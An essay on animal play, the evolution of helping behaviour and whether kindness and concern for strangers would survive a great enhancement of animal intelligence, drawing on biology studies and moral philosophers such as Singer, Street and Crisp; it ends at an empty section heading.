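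Male great bowerbirds lay out stones and bones so that the smallest are nearest the bower and the largest furthest away. When John Endler and his colleagues reversed the order, the males restored it. Tastes differ within a species. In some mountains of western New Guinea, male Vogelkop bowerbirds build a roofed hut and arrange bright fruit and flowers in front of it. In others, they build an open tower of sticks and prefer drab objects such as snail shells.

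Biologists disagree about why females have such preferences. The ornithologist Richard Prum argued in *The Evolution of Beauty* (2017) that much of what animals find attractive indicates nothing useful about a mate. A female that likes blue tends to have daughters that share her taste and sons that inherit their father's tendency to collect blue things. These sons attract other females that like blue, so the taste and the display can spread together even if the display is unrelated to a male's health or strength.

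Prum's critics think that females usually learn something about a male from his display. Rival males steal blue feathers and wreck one another's bowers, so a well-stocked bower may show that its owner can defend it. It may also show that he is clever. Satin bowerbirds dislike red objects near their bowers, so Borgia and his colleagues put red objects under a transparent cover. The males that removed the cover fastest also mated with more females. A later study of spotted bowerbirds found no link between problem-solving and mating. Prum's view is hard to confirm or refute, because a display that seems to indicate nothing may indicate a quality that nobody has measured.

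For an enhanced female bowerbird, the dispute matters less than how narrow her taste is, because she could read both sides and still like blue. If her interest in blue feathers is confined to courtship, it would be a rather limited love of art, and enhancement might leave her with little interest in art at other times. Males seem more likely to have a broader interest. They maintain their bowers for months, and young satin bowerbirds build clumsy practice bowers for years before they have any chance of mating, which looks a good deal like play.

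### The same pleasure in different games

Species that enjoy play do not all enjoy the same games. Ravens, which store food, often hide their toys. New Caledonian crows and Goffin's cockatoos, which are good at physical problems, more often combine objects. The contrafreeloading paper cites this comparison as evidence that a bird's play depends more on how its species lives than on which species it is related to. Play fights also differ between species. *Play partner preferences among groups of unfamiliar juvenile male rats* explains that young rats compete to nuzzle the back of each other's necks, while other species aim for whichever part of the body their adults bite, rub or groom.

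An enhanced raven might develop an elaborate culture of hiding things, in which some caches became famous and ravens argued about style. Humans could probably see the point of that, since children like hiding things too. The pleasures of an enhanced bee might be much harder to understand. But people already find some human pastimes, such as cricket, incomprehensible without thinking them worthless, and can still be glad that others enjoy them.

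Enhancement could also give animals more opportunity to play, since they play mostly when they are well fed and safe. Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest that male bees rolled each ball for longer than females did because they had more free time. But many species play less as they grow up. Adult rats, for example, still play-fight, but less often. An enhanced adult with unlimited leisure might therefore play very little, unless it came from a species like the kea, whose adults still play.

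Humans would easily recognise some animal games as play but would not welcome them. Cats play with live mice, and killer whales toss seals into the air. The cat may well enjoy the game, but the mouse is not a willing partner. A fight between rats is play only if both cooperate and take turns. Humans would have much less to fear from an enhanced animal that liked cooperative games than from one that preferred to play with struggling animals.

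## Which dispositions recur across evolved minds, and why?

Rats, ravens and bumblebees all seem to play. Their last common ancestor was probably a simple sea animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. That animal is unlikely to have played, so play has probably evolved more than once. If a disposition keeps evolving in separate lineages, we have some reason to expect it in other evolved minds too.

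### Counting origins

Chimpanzees and bonobos both form friendships, but they probably inherited the tendency from a common ancestor. If so, it evolved once, and the two species count as one case. Vampire bats also form friendships, and they count as a second case if the common ancestor of bats and apes did not form them.

Behaviour rarely leaves fossils, so biologists infer what an ancestor did from its living descendants and use statistical methods that account for the similarity of close relatives. But *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* warns that comparisons between species rarely remove every confounding factor, and that their results can change a lot depending on the variables chosen.

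Helping seems to have evolved many times. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* lists experiments with positive results in rodents, the dog family, whales and dolphins, corvids, parrots and fish. The list leaves out negative results, though, and researchers mostly test social species.

Two species can also evolve helping behaviour separately from the same inherited parts. Prairie voles need oxytocin to console their partners. Birds have a very similar hormone, mesotocin, and both descend from one hormone in a distant common ancestor. In 2020 Juan Duque and his colleagues reported that pinyon jays became more generous after a dose of mesotocin. Even if helping evolved separately in jays and voles, the feelings behind it may partly go back to that ancestor.

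All this evidence comes from one planet, so however many times helping has evolved on Earth, we can't infer how often it evolves elsewhere. If we had a theory of why it evolves, we would at least know what conditions to look for.

### Helping relatives

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection can favour helping a relative even when the helper has fewer offspring as a result. According to Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is 0.5 for full siblings.

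Suppose a raven with a rare gene for helping gives up one chick so that its full sister can raise three more. The lost chick had a one-in-two chance of inheriting the gene, so on average helping loses half a copy. The sister has a one-in-two chance of carrying the gene and would pass it to half of her extra chicks, so on average helping adds three-quarters of a copy. The gene therefore spreads. Hamilton's rule is the same comparison with both numbers doubled: the sister's relatedness to the raven, *r*, is 0.5, and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one chick given up. For a half-sister, *r* is 0.25 and the result is 0.75, so the same sacrifice would not help the gene spread.

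Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, tested Hamilton's rule on small songbirds that often help at relatives' nests. The helpers were less likely to survive, but the benefits to their relatives were large enough to satisfy the rule. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* used robots whose artificial genomes mutated and evolved. The genes interacted in ways that broke several of the rule's usual assumptions, but the rule still correctly predicted when altruism would evolve. Robots have no animal ancestors, so the rule does not seem to depend on anything peculiar to life on Earth.

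Biologists still argue about how much Hamilton's rule explains. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that the rule's most general form covers all natural selection, even where *r* is zero, which makes it very abstract. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) argues that there is a family of rules, and that the right one depends on how an animal's own behaviour and that of others affect its reproduction.

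An animal cannot measure relatedness, so it has to rely on cues such as having grown up in the same nest. It can therefore become attached to non-relatives. In the seesaw test with four parrot species, Brucks and colleagues found that birds gave more food to companions they were close to, and more to non-relatives than to relatives. The birds lived in captive groups with few possible mates, so some of the giving may have been courtship.

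### Exchange and reputation

Helping can also evolve between unrelated animals if the recipient later returns the favour, as the biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971. Suppose that two bats regularly feed each other, and that giving a meal lowers a bat's fitness by 1 unit while receiving one raises it by 3. After each round, they have a chance *w* of meeting for another. Two helpers can expect 1/(1 − *w*) rounds and each gains 2 per round, so each expects to gain 2/(1 − *w*) in total. A cheat gains 3 in the first round and then nothing, because its partner stops feeding it. Helping is the better strategy when 2/(1 − *w*) is more than 3, which means that *w* must be above one third. In general, *w* must exceed *c*/*b*, where *c* is the fitness lost by giving a meal and *b* is the fitness gained by receiving one.

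The calculation assumes that the partner also returns favours. A lone helper among cheats only loses food, so some other process, perhaps kinship, has to get the exchange started.

Extra food matters most to somebody who is starving, so a meal can be worth more to the recipient than to the giver. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) gives the example of hunters who share large catches. They survive unlucky spells because others share with them, and so outlast hunters who keep everything. In the wet season, big-game hunters among the Hadza of Tanzania succeeded on only about one hunting day in 37. Vallstrom concludes that anything that evolves will come under similar pressure to cooperate. This is plausible for individuals that meet repeatedly, need one another and have varying luck, but the argument does not establish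 how common those conditions are.

Even on Earth, repaying favours may be less common than the theory suggests. *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* describes it as rare in most social animals other than humans. Some animals may follow looser rules. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse* reports that whether a reindeer nurses another mother's calf depends partly on whether that mother has nursed hers, and partly on whether any mother has. Responding to help from any mother takes much less memory, because the reindeer does not have to remember which one helped her.

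If animals can choose their partners, one that cheats may lose other partners as well as the one it cheated. Suppose two hunters catch 6 units of food together. A fair hunter takes 3 and a greedy one takes 4. If others avoid the greedy hunter, so that it finds a partner only half as often, it averages 2 while the fair hunter still gets 3. Selection can then favour fairness, or at least a reputation for it.

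Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated how a population might come to assign reputations. Under the norm that emerged, individuals earned a good reputation by helping those with a good reputation and refusing to help those with a bad one. Helping an individual with a bad reputation earned the helper a bad reputation too. An enhanced animal from a species with such a history might therefore feel obliged to let an individual with a bad reputation go hungry. Little evidence so far suggests that other animals choose partners this way, since the macaques and bonobos in the experiments with helpers and hinderers showed no preference for helpers.

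### Needing one another

An animal may benefit from helping a companion simply because it needs the companion alive, which biologists call interdependence. Suppose that every unit of benefit to the companion is worth 0.4 units to the helper, because the companion warns it of hawks. If the helper gives up 1 unit to provide the companion with 3, this brings it 1.2 units, even if the two are unrelated and the companion never returns the favour.

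Interdependence may explain why females in the corvid study landed on the perch more often if their species bred cooperatively. The result is odd because in many such species, most of the helpers at wild nests are male. Horn and colleagues suggest that a female depends heavily on helpers while she sits on her eggs, so she may be generous all year to keep them in the group.

Animals that raise young together depend heavily on one another. Kinship often matters too, because many helpers are older siblings of the young. In some species, group members punish an animal that does not help, an arrangement biologists call "pay to stay".

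According to the cooperative-breeding hypothesis, species that share childcare evolve a general readiness to help their companions. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* says that, averaged across many cultures, people other than the mother provide about half of human childcare after early infancy, whereas in other apes the mother does almost all of it. Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik, in *Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution*, propose that human ancestors already had the intelligence of apes when they evolved this readiness to help. Enhancing a marmoset would reverse the order by adding intelligence to an animal that already shares childcare.

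In a 2014 comparison of primates, Burkart and colleagues tested the infant-care hypothesis against several others, including brain size, tolerance, cooperative hunting and strong bonds. They scored each by how well it predicted which species delivered food to their group-mates. The closest rival, pair bonding, scored 16 points behind infant care, and a gap of more than ten usually means that the weaker explanation has very little support.

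### How good a test are the birds?

Researchers originally based the cooperative-breeding hypothesis on the generosity of marmosets, as Horn and colleagues note in their first magpie paper, so marmosets are not an independent test of it. Neither are humans, whose generosity it was meant to explain. The remaining cooperative breeders in the primate comparison, the tamarins, are close relatives of marmosets. The comparison shows that species with less shared care tended to be less generous, but it does not include another case in which cooperative breeding evolved independently.

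Birds provide new cases, since the cooperatively breeding magpies, crows and eclectus parrots all scored highly. They represent at most three separate origins of cooperative breeding. Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, cite evidence that it arose about 30 million years ago in the larger group of birds that includes the crow family. Magpies and crows may have inherited it from the same ancestor, which would leave two origins. If any species had an even chance of scoring highly for some unrelated reason, two successes would occur by luck one time in four, and three one time in eight.

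The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. When Horn and colleagues allowed for shared ancestry, cooperative breeding still predicted how often corvids landed, but the result was only just significant. Among the 12 birds that passed both controls, those from cooperatively breeding species landed no more often than the others. The corresponding difference in parrots was not significant at the usual threshold.

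Horn and colleagues' corvid study also measured infant care slightly differently, by asking whether anyone besides the two parents helped. Burkart and colleagues counted care by anyone except the mother. Fathers help to raise the young in all eight corvid species, so by Burkart and colleagues' measure even ravens and Siberian jays share infant care. Thornton and colleagues object to combining these two kinds of care, because only help from non-parents makes a species a cooperative breeder.

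Several species do not fit the link between cooperative breeding and generosity. Cotton-top tamarins and meerkats breed cooperatively, but Horn and colleagues cite experiments in which neither was generous. Blue-headed macaws, galahs and one group of New Caledonian crows delivered a lot of food to others but, as far as anyone knows, do not breed cooperatively. Rats and vampire bats also help companions in some circumstances, though they lack the system of helpers that marmosets have.

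Differences within species make comparisons between species harder. *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees* (van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 groups and found that the two species overlapped substantially in how well group members tolerated one another around food. Together, the experiments with primates and birds suggest that cooperative breeding makes helping more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

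### Different motives for the same act

Even if shared childcare reliably produced helpful animals, we would not know what an enhanced marmoset cared about. A marmoset may feed an infant equally well whether it is fond of the infant or fears punishment, and selection would then do little to favour one motive over the other.

Thornton and colleagues argue that helpers may not need any new motive, because the hormones and infant signals that make parents care for their young could work on helpers too. In the wild, marmosets and tamarins give food almost only to the young. They mostly let an infant take food after it begs, and they often resist. When one adult gets food from another, the dominant female has usually stolen it. This is hard to reconcile with a general wish to feed others, although a helper could still be fond of the infants.

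Affection is useful to an animal that cannot calculate the benefits of helping others. A bat cannot predict whether it will meet another bat again, but if it grows fond of bats that groom and feed it, it will usually help those likely to help it in return. A much cleverer bat could calculate when helping would benefit it, and help only then. Its friends might not notice the difference until one of them became too old to return a favour and the bat stopped helping. This leaves open whether affection would last in a mind able to revise its own motives.

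Partners also need some assurance that an animal will not cheat them. Love and guilt can provide it, because an animal that would feel miserable after cheating has a reason not to cheat even when nobody is watching. Honesty could also help, because members of a species that could not lie about their intentions would know whom to trust. Legibility, the ability of others to read a mind's plans directly, could help too. Creatures with legible minds might cooperate as reliably as close friends without feeling anything for one another. No animal on Earth can read another's plans in this way, which may be one reason social feelings were so useful here.

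### A clever animal without company

Octopuses can open jars and learn mazes. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, so their intelligence evolved independently of ours. In most species the young drift away soon after hatching. Adults usually live alone and sometimes eat one another.

Under these conditions, natural selection would rarely favour helping. Siblings scatter, so an octopus has little chance to help them. Two octopuses that meet may never meet again, so *w* is very small. No other octopus helps a mother raise her young, and an octopus does not generally need companions to find food. Octopuses are intelligent, but as the theory predicts, they are not known to feed or comfort one another.

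Octopuses have some dispositions that humans would recognise. A mother typically guards her eggs without eating and dies around the time they hatch. In 1999 Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson reported that two of eight captive octopuses repeatedly squirted water at a floating bottle, which looked like play. Some octopuses hunt alongside fish, and in 2024 Eduardo Sampaio and his colleagues described them punching fish in these groups. An octopus can benefit from hunting with fish without being fond of them.

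Orangutans are a less extreme case. Adults spend much of their time alone, but the young stay with their mothers for years. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* mentions a test that included bonobos and orangutans, in which only the orangutans handed tools to distressed partners. So an animal that lives mostly alone as an adult can still have some disposition to help, at least if it has a long childhood and social relatives.

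### Which dispositions to expect

The evidence from living animals and the theory together suggest roughly how widespread each disposition is:

| Disposition | Breadth across lineages | Strength of evidence | Likely cause | Octopuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care of young | Mammals, birds, many fish, some frogs and insects | Very strong | Relatedness | Guard eggs only |
| Attachment to individuals | Many mammals and birds | Strong | Care of young, interdependence | Not known |
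| Helping group-mates | Several groups of mammals and birds, some fish and insects | Good for behaviour, weak for motives | Relatedness, exchange, interdependence | Not known |
| Fairness | Humans, possibly bonobos and dogs | Weak outside humans | Choice of partners, upbringing | Not known |
| Concern for strangers | Humans, possibly bonobos and rats | Weak outside humans | Tolerance of neighbours, culture | Not known |
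| Play | Many mammals and birds, possibly some reptiles, fish and bees | Strong in mammals and birds | Practice, safety and spare time | Possibly |

Care of young is the disposition an evolved mind is most likely to have, because offspring carry their parents' genes and often die without help. But an evolved mind may lack it, since many animals lay large numbers of eggs and leave them.

Concern for strangers is the hardest disposition to explain. A stranger is usually unrelated, may never return a favour and contributes nothing to the helper's survival. Helping a stranger does not improve the helper's reputation either if nobody else is watching. The theories that explain why an animal helps its companions therefore also explain why it usually does not help strangers. Humans who send money to strangers abroad may be extending feelings that evolved for companions, or following principles they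 learned from others.

Hostile dispositions recur too. Infanticide by males is widespread among mammals, partly because a male that kills another male's infant usually loses no relative. An enhanced animal could therefore love its own young deeply and still kill the young of others.

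## Would these dispositions survive a great increase in intelligence?

A raven is fond of its young because fond ravens left more offspring. If the raven became far more intelligent, it might find better ways to get what that fondness used to provide. It could also examine the fondness and decide whether to keep it. This is reflection, in which a mind examines and revises its own motives.

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence argue about a similar case, in which other agents reward a developing mind for treating them well. Optimists think such a mind could come to care about others, as humans do. Sceptics give four reasons to doubt this. Other traits could provide the benefits that kindness gave human ancestors. Human kindness is full of details that could easily have turned out differently. Empathy may depend on a peculiarity of how human brains understand other people.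 Finally, a mind that starts to resolve conflicts among its motives may discard kindness.

Most of these doubts are about whether kindness would arise in a mind that began without it, but a prairie vole already grooms its frightened partner. To extend their doubts to an enhanced vole, the sceptics would have to show that greater intelligence removes this disposition or makes it work badly.

### Substitutes for kindness

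Honesty or openly readable plans could hold an alliance together without affection, and some artificial minds might merge with their allies. Similarly, an enhanced vampire bat would no longer need friends to keep it from starving, because it could store blood for bad nights or sign a contract with its roost-mates.

Humans have already gone through a change like this. Banks, insurers and courts now do much of what friends and relatives once did, yet people still have friends. A motive does not fade in an individual just because it has stopped being useful, though natural selection may remove it over generations.

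People's motives have also drifted far from reproduction without becoming uncaring. A man could cheaply have hundreds of children by donating sperm, but very few try. People also adopt unrelated children and pay to protect tigers.

The human example is seriously limited, though, because humans became powerful mainly by accumulating knowledge and tools, while their brains changed little. They have never been able to rewrite their own motives. A bat that could edit its brain would keep its affection only if it wanted to. Its descendants might also lose the affection gradually, if contracts worked just as well as friendship and friendship took up time.

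### The details of kindness

A mind can care about its partners in many ways. It may adopt a few of their aims or nearly all of them. It may or may not forgive a partner that lets it down once, and it may resent some kinds of cheating but not others. Humans have their own tendencies in these respects, and their own failings, such as becoming corrupt when they gain power. A different mind might become treacherous in circumstances that nobody had thought to guard against.

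This doubt applies to animals almost as well as to machines. Voles comfort cagemates but not strangers, marmosets share less when they are hungry, and male jackdaws keep their distance from a frightened mate. A chimpanzee that gained overwhelming power over its neighbours could behave much worse without any change in its motives.

Critics of the sceptics reply that kindness may be common even if it depends on circumstances. They have a point about care of young and attachment to companions, but concern for strangers is much rarer, and most humans would have to rely on it.

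### Feeling what others feel

Humans may understand one another with the same mental processes they use to understand themselves. This would be efficient, because people resemble one another, and it would explain why imagining somebody else's pain can hurt. An artificial mind might have nothing that corresponds to pain, or might use completely separate processes to represent people and itself. In either case, it could predict what would hurt a person without feeling anything.

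The argument is much weaker for mammals, whose brains and emotions resemble ours. In 2019 Maria Carrillo, Christian Keysers, Valeria Gazzola and their colleagues reported that some neurons in a rat's cingulate cortex responded both when the rat received a shock and when it saw another rat receive one. This region is also active when people feel pain or watch others in pain. When the researchers deactivated it, rats froze less when they saw another rat in distress. Rats therefore seem to have something like the shared machinery that the sceptics suspect only humans have, although freezing is a sign of shared fear and need not involve concern.

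Birds are harder to judge. Their brains are arranged differently from ours, but ravens may become disappointed when they see another raven disappointed, so different brain structures could produce similar feelings. Octopuses are the hardest to judge because their nervous systems evolved almost entirely separately from ours.

Even in a mammal, the result would depend on how the enhancers raised its intelligence. If they enlarged the circuits a rat already uses to understand other rats, it might feel more for others as it understood them better. If they added a separate reasoning system, the rat could work out what another rat felt without using those circuits. People can understand a chess opponent's difficulties in this detached way, and some very intelligent people understand their victims that way too.

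The optimists also reply that genes build a brain that learns values, rather than writing a list of values into it. Most children learn to care about at least some other people, and this learning tolerates considerable variation. People born blind never see a smile or a tear, yet they do not seem to care less about others. If kindness in animals develops as robustly, it might withstand some changes to the brain.

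However, a great increase in intelligence would be a much larger change than blindness, and it might alter the learning process itself. Moreover, human learning usually makes people kind to their friends, but much less often makes them kind to weaker creatures they don't need. Humans would be in roughly the position of those creatures relative to a vastly enhanced animal.

### Conflicting motives

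The doubt about reflection applies to any mind that can revise itself. An enhanced raven might be generous when it looks at its hungry mate but ruthless when it thinks about alliances in general. If it noticed the conflict, it might decide that the general reasoning was correct. It could then replace its generosity with a policy that kept its allies just as loyal.

When motives conflict, the stronger one does not always prevail. A person may greatly enjoy mocking rivals but eventually stop because of a slight doubt about it. Others read a few philosophy books and become committed nihilists. Two ravens with nearly the same feelings could therefore end up with very different values if they resolved their conflicts in slightly different ways.

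A mind that cares about others has some reason to keep caring about them. Most parents would refuse a pill that stopped them loving their children, however much time and money it would save, because they love their children when they make the choice. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to argue that agents try to preserve their final goals. But a motive can influence the decision only if it is active when the mind decides. An enhanced raven might love its mate while at the nest but feel nothing in particular while planning changes to its own mind, and so might not try to preserve that love.

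### A magpie that feeds only the companions it can see

In the seesaw experiment, azure-winged magpies fed group-mates in the same aviary. Suppose an enhanced magpie looks back on its life and notices that it has only ever fed companions it could see. An old friend now lives in another aviary and is just as hungry as the birds here, but the magpie has never felt any urge to send it food.

The magpie might conclude that it had made a mistake. It wanted its friends to eat, and seeing them was only a way to know when they were hungry. Now that it can find this out in other ways, it arranges deliveries to the other aviary. If it keeps thinking this way, it may start to wonder about magpies it has never met.

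The magpie might instead see no inconsistency to correct. It may like feeding the birds in front of it without wanting to feed birds everywhere, just as plenty of people love cooking for guests but have no wish to run a canteen.

An enhanced magpie might instead lose respect for the urge. An impulse that starts when the magpie sees another bird and stops when that bird goes behind a wall can look like a mere reflex. A magpie with other goals might find it a nuisance and get rid of it.

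The outcome probably depends most on what the magpie originally wanted. If it wanted its friend not to be hungry, the wall makes no difference, and it has a reason to extend its help to birds in another aviary. If it wanted company or enjoyed watching birds eat, it gains nothing by sending food there. Experimenters could investigate this in ordinary magpies by letting them deliver food to a companion that then ate out of sight and could not join them. A magpie that kept delivering food would be a better candidate for enhancement than one that stopped.

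How the magpie deals with inconsistency also matters. If it followed a rule of treating similar cases alike, it would have to feed both friends or neither, but the rule wouldn't determine which. If it followed a rule of changing itself as little as possible, it would keep its habits. The time needed to help more birds matters too. Feeding one absent friend takes a few minutes, but feeding every hungry magpie in East Asia could take a lifetime, unless the magpie was clever enough to automate the work.

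An absent friend probably has a good chance of being fed by an enhanced magpie, because magpies form bonds and an enhanced one would remember its friend vividly. A stranger has less chance, because the magpie has no bond with it to remember. Any concern for strangers would have to come from something else.

### Singer's escalator

Reasoning might extend altruism beyond relatives and partners who return favours. In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) accepts that altruism began with these two groups, but argues that reason then extended it further. He compares reasoning to stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. The people who first counted by cutting notches in a stick did not foresee square roots, but counting led there by logical steps. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes once opened Euclid's geometry at a theorem he thought impossible, traced the proof back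 to its axioms, and had to accept it.

The ethical escalator starts when animals that can talk ask one another to justify what they do. Suppose a magpie takes another's mealworms but objects when anyone takes its own. The flock asks what the difference is. "They are mine" will not persuade the others, since each could say the same. The magpie needs a reason the whole flock could accept, such as that it stood guard while the others fed. It may offer this reason purely out of self-interest, but it has now committed itself to feeding any bird that stands guard.

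Singer argues that "it benefits my flock" is no justification between flocks, just as "it benefits me" is no justification within one. A mind that notices this will find it arbitrary to limit its concern to its own group, and then to its own species. He concludes that the interests of every creature that can feel deserve equal consideration, and he expects rational social beings to tend towards impartiality even "in some remote galaxy".

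As evidence, he notes that versions of the golden rule appear in Jewish, Chinese and Indian traditions, apparently independently. He also describes blood donation in Britain, where more than a million people a year gave blood to strangers without payment. When a researcher asked thousands of donors why they had first given, fewer than 2% offered a self-interested reason. He thinks natural selection should have removed a general feeling of benevolence towards strangers, but could not easily remove reasoning because it is too useful. On this view, an animal made more intelligent should become more impartial.

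But 94% of people in Britain did not give blood, and Singer admits that many of them probably reasoned as well as the donors. He cites studies in which children who were better at imagining another person's position were also more generous, but other studies he mentions found no link between reasoning and altruism. He thinks a clever mind can escape his conclusion by adopting a convenient false belief, by not thinking about the subject, or by arguing impartially in public while serving itself in private. He expects most people to find such hypocrisy uncomfortable because they have emotional ties to those they deceive. An enhanced magpie might well be uncomfortable about deceiving its own flock, but this would not protect the magpies in the next valley, because it has no such ties to them.

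The argument itself also has a gap, which Singer acknowledged in an afterword thirty years later. A mind can recognise the fact that its interests are one set among many without concluding that they are no more important than the others, because that conclusion is a moral judgement. A magpie could understand this fact perfectly and still put its own flock first. Singer became more open to the idea of objective moral truths, which might close the gap if every sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise them.

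### What widened human concern

Concern for strangers differs greatly between societies and periods, even though human mental capacities have hardly changed for a very long time. Something other than intelligence must explain most of that difference, so reasoning ability alone is not enough to widen concern.

Trade may have helped to widen moral concern. Edward Westermarck, an early twentieth-century student of morality, thought that concern had widened because communities had grown, and Singer accepts that exchange between groups would help to spread gratitude and fairness. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups that used money and traded with other communities had more stories about trust, helpful behaviour and moral rules that apply to everyone. This is mainly a correlation, though Enke offers tentative evidence that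 trade was partly the cause.

Experiments with money support the same conclusion. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* describes two projects covering 24 societies, from Siberia to New Guinea. People in societies with more market trade tended to divide money more evenly with anonymous partners, even when nobody could punish them for being selfish. Differences in wealth, education and community size did not explain this. A study of 57 Ethiopian communities whose members are tied to their land by custom suggests that the pattern is not the result of fair-minded people moving to places with markets.

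Markets affect morality differently in different places. Chen and Reinhart (2025), in *Markets and morality*, randomly assigned workers in several countries to different working conditions. In poorer countries, making workers compete for pay strengthened their commitment to moral rules, especially towards outsiders. In a review, Enke also emphasises kinship systems, political institutions and ecology, which change how much people gain from dealing with strangers.

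Security also seems to matter. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped harsh conditions. It can shrink if those conditions return. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'*, explain that on this theory people who believe they are under threat become more hostile to outsiders, even if the threat isn't real.

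Reasoning is still important despite these findings. People needed it to design courts and argue against slavery, and they needed language to pass on the results. An enhanced flock could develop both reasoning and language, perhaps much faster than humans did. It could also make itself safe and well fed, which should favour wider concern if Buchanan and Powell are right. But a single enhanced raven would have nobody to argue with and might gain little from trading with ordinary ravens or people. Its intelligence alone would not recreate the circumstances in which human concern widened.

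### What would a human upbringing add?

People could provide some of those circumstances by raising the animal themselves. Reports from the many families and scientists who have raised apes at home suggest that a human upbringing can change whom an ape treats as a companion. Between 1913 and 1916, the Russian psychologist Nadezhda Ladygina-Kohts kept a young chimpanzee called Joni at her Moscow home. When he climbed onto the roof and refused to come down, calling him didn't work, but if she pretended to cry, he hurried to her and looked around as if for whoever had hurt her. Viki, a chimpanzee whom an American couple raised from 1947, once sorted photographs of people and animals into two piles. She put her own picture with the people and her chimpanzee father's with the animals.

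Experiments give some support to these anecdotes, which come from people who loved the apes they described. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that three young chimpanzees raised by people readily handed their caretaker objects she was reaching for. The chimpanzees did not help in more complicated situations, where 18-month-old children often did. In an earlier experiment, Tomasello and his colleagues found that apes raised among people copied new actions about as well as young children, while apes raised by their own mothers did much worse. An ape that copies people more closely could presumably learn more of their manners, and perhaps some of their values.

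Human care can also weaken an ape's ties to other apes. In 2013 Zanna Clay and Frans de Waal reported that young bonobos raised by their mothers were more likely to comfort others than hand-reared orphans were. The orphans had also lost their mothers, often violently, so human care may not be the cause. In 2014 Hani Freeman and Stephen Ross compared 60 chimpanzees, including former pets and performers, and found that those with less early contact with other chimpanzees groomed less as adults. Friendships between chimpanzees depend a good deal on grooming, so people who wanted to enhance a kind chimpanzee might do better to leave it with its mother for its first few years.

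An ape's affection for its human family does not reliably extend to other people, or stop it from attacking those it knows well. In 2009 a chimpanzee called Travis, who had lived in a Connecticut home almost since birth, attacked and nearly killed his owner's friend, whom he had known for years. Most families that keep chimpanzees give them up at a much younger age, because adults are strong and hard to control.

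None of these apes could follow much of an explanation, and explanations are a large part of a human upbringing. Parents tell a child why it should share with a cousin it dislikes, and that people far away feel hunger too. An enhanced chimpanzee could understand all this, argue back, and read about people it would never meet, so a human upbringing would probably affect it more than it affected the apes raised so far. But it would also learn from what people did, including how they treated unenhanced chimpanzees.

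## Would a clever enough mind of any origin discover the same values?

An enhanced chimpanzee could learn some human values from the people who raised it. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether it could discover them alone, as it could discover the theorems of geometry. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone values, so a good enough reasoner might find them. Constructivists hold that a creature's reasons for acting depend on what it already cares about. Kantians hold that any creature able to act for reasons is thereby committed to respecting others.

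Animals with strange starting values are the best test of these views. One is a worker bee with the conscience that Darwin imagined, who thinks it her duty to kill her brothers. Another is a male lion. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) imagines reflective creatures that had evolved like lions. The males would often feel that circumstances demanded killing cubs that were not their own, and the females would not hold it against them. Suppose the bee and the lion gain minds well above the human level and have plenty of time to think.

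### Truths that reason can find

A bee and a chimpanzee that learned arithmetic would both conclude that 7 + 5 = 12, however differently they had lived. Realists think some moral truths are like this. Crisp (2025) explains in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that if a moral principle is true and reasoning alone can establish it, we should expect rational beings to converge on it, other things being equal.

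Peter Singer and the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend universal benevolence, the principle that we should do what is best for the well-being of all. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), they argue that natural selection cannot explain why anyone accepts this principle, because selection would not have favoured concern for strangers who will never cooperate with us. They think the most likely explanation is that people who accept the principle have used their reason and seen that it is true.

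Singer had already argued that reasoning is too useful for natural selection to remove. *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (Hauskeller, 2015) quotes a fuller version from an earlier paper by the two philosophers, which says that reason "comes as a package". They argue that people could not have the reasoning they need to survive without also being able to do advanced physics and understand moral truths. On this view, an enhanced bee that could reason would also have these abilities.

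If they are right, the bee would realise that her brothers' well-being counts as much as anyone's. She might still kill some of them. Worker bees drive the males out in autumn, when the males eat honey that the colony needs for the winter. If the honey would otherwise run out, having fewer males might be best for everyone. But she would first try to store more honey, the kind of milder solution Sidgwick expected from a superior bee. The lion would have less excuse for killing cubs, since he does it only to breed sooner.

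As Singer did in his earlier book, they appeal to similar principles in several religious traditions. Crisp objects that these traditions mostly base kindness on particular roles or on reciprocity, which is very different from impersonal concern for everyone. He also suspects that most rational people would reject the idea that they owe their own children no more than they owe anyone else.

Crisp does find a more modest principle undeniable: there is always some reason to produce more happiness, though other considerations may outweigh it. He imagines visiting two planets. On one, rational beings sacrifice something valuable for no reason. On the other, they give up their own good for others and attach no importance to whose good it is. He finds the first group's rationality more doubtful than the second's. The lion could probably accept this principle too, but that would not save the cubs,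 because he could decide that his own interests outweighed theirs. Every reasonable mind might accept a principle this weak, but it may not change what a strange animal does.

Human philosophers have also failed to converge on the same values. Crisp thinks that equally capable people who keep disagreeing about ethics should suspend judgement. Much better minds might resolve these disagreements, but the best reasoners so far provide little evidence that reason leads everyone to the same values.

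### Seeing the truth and acting on it

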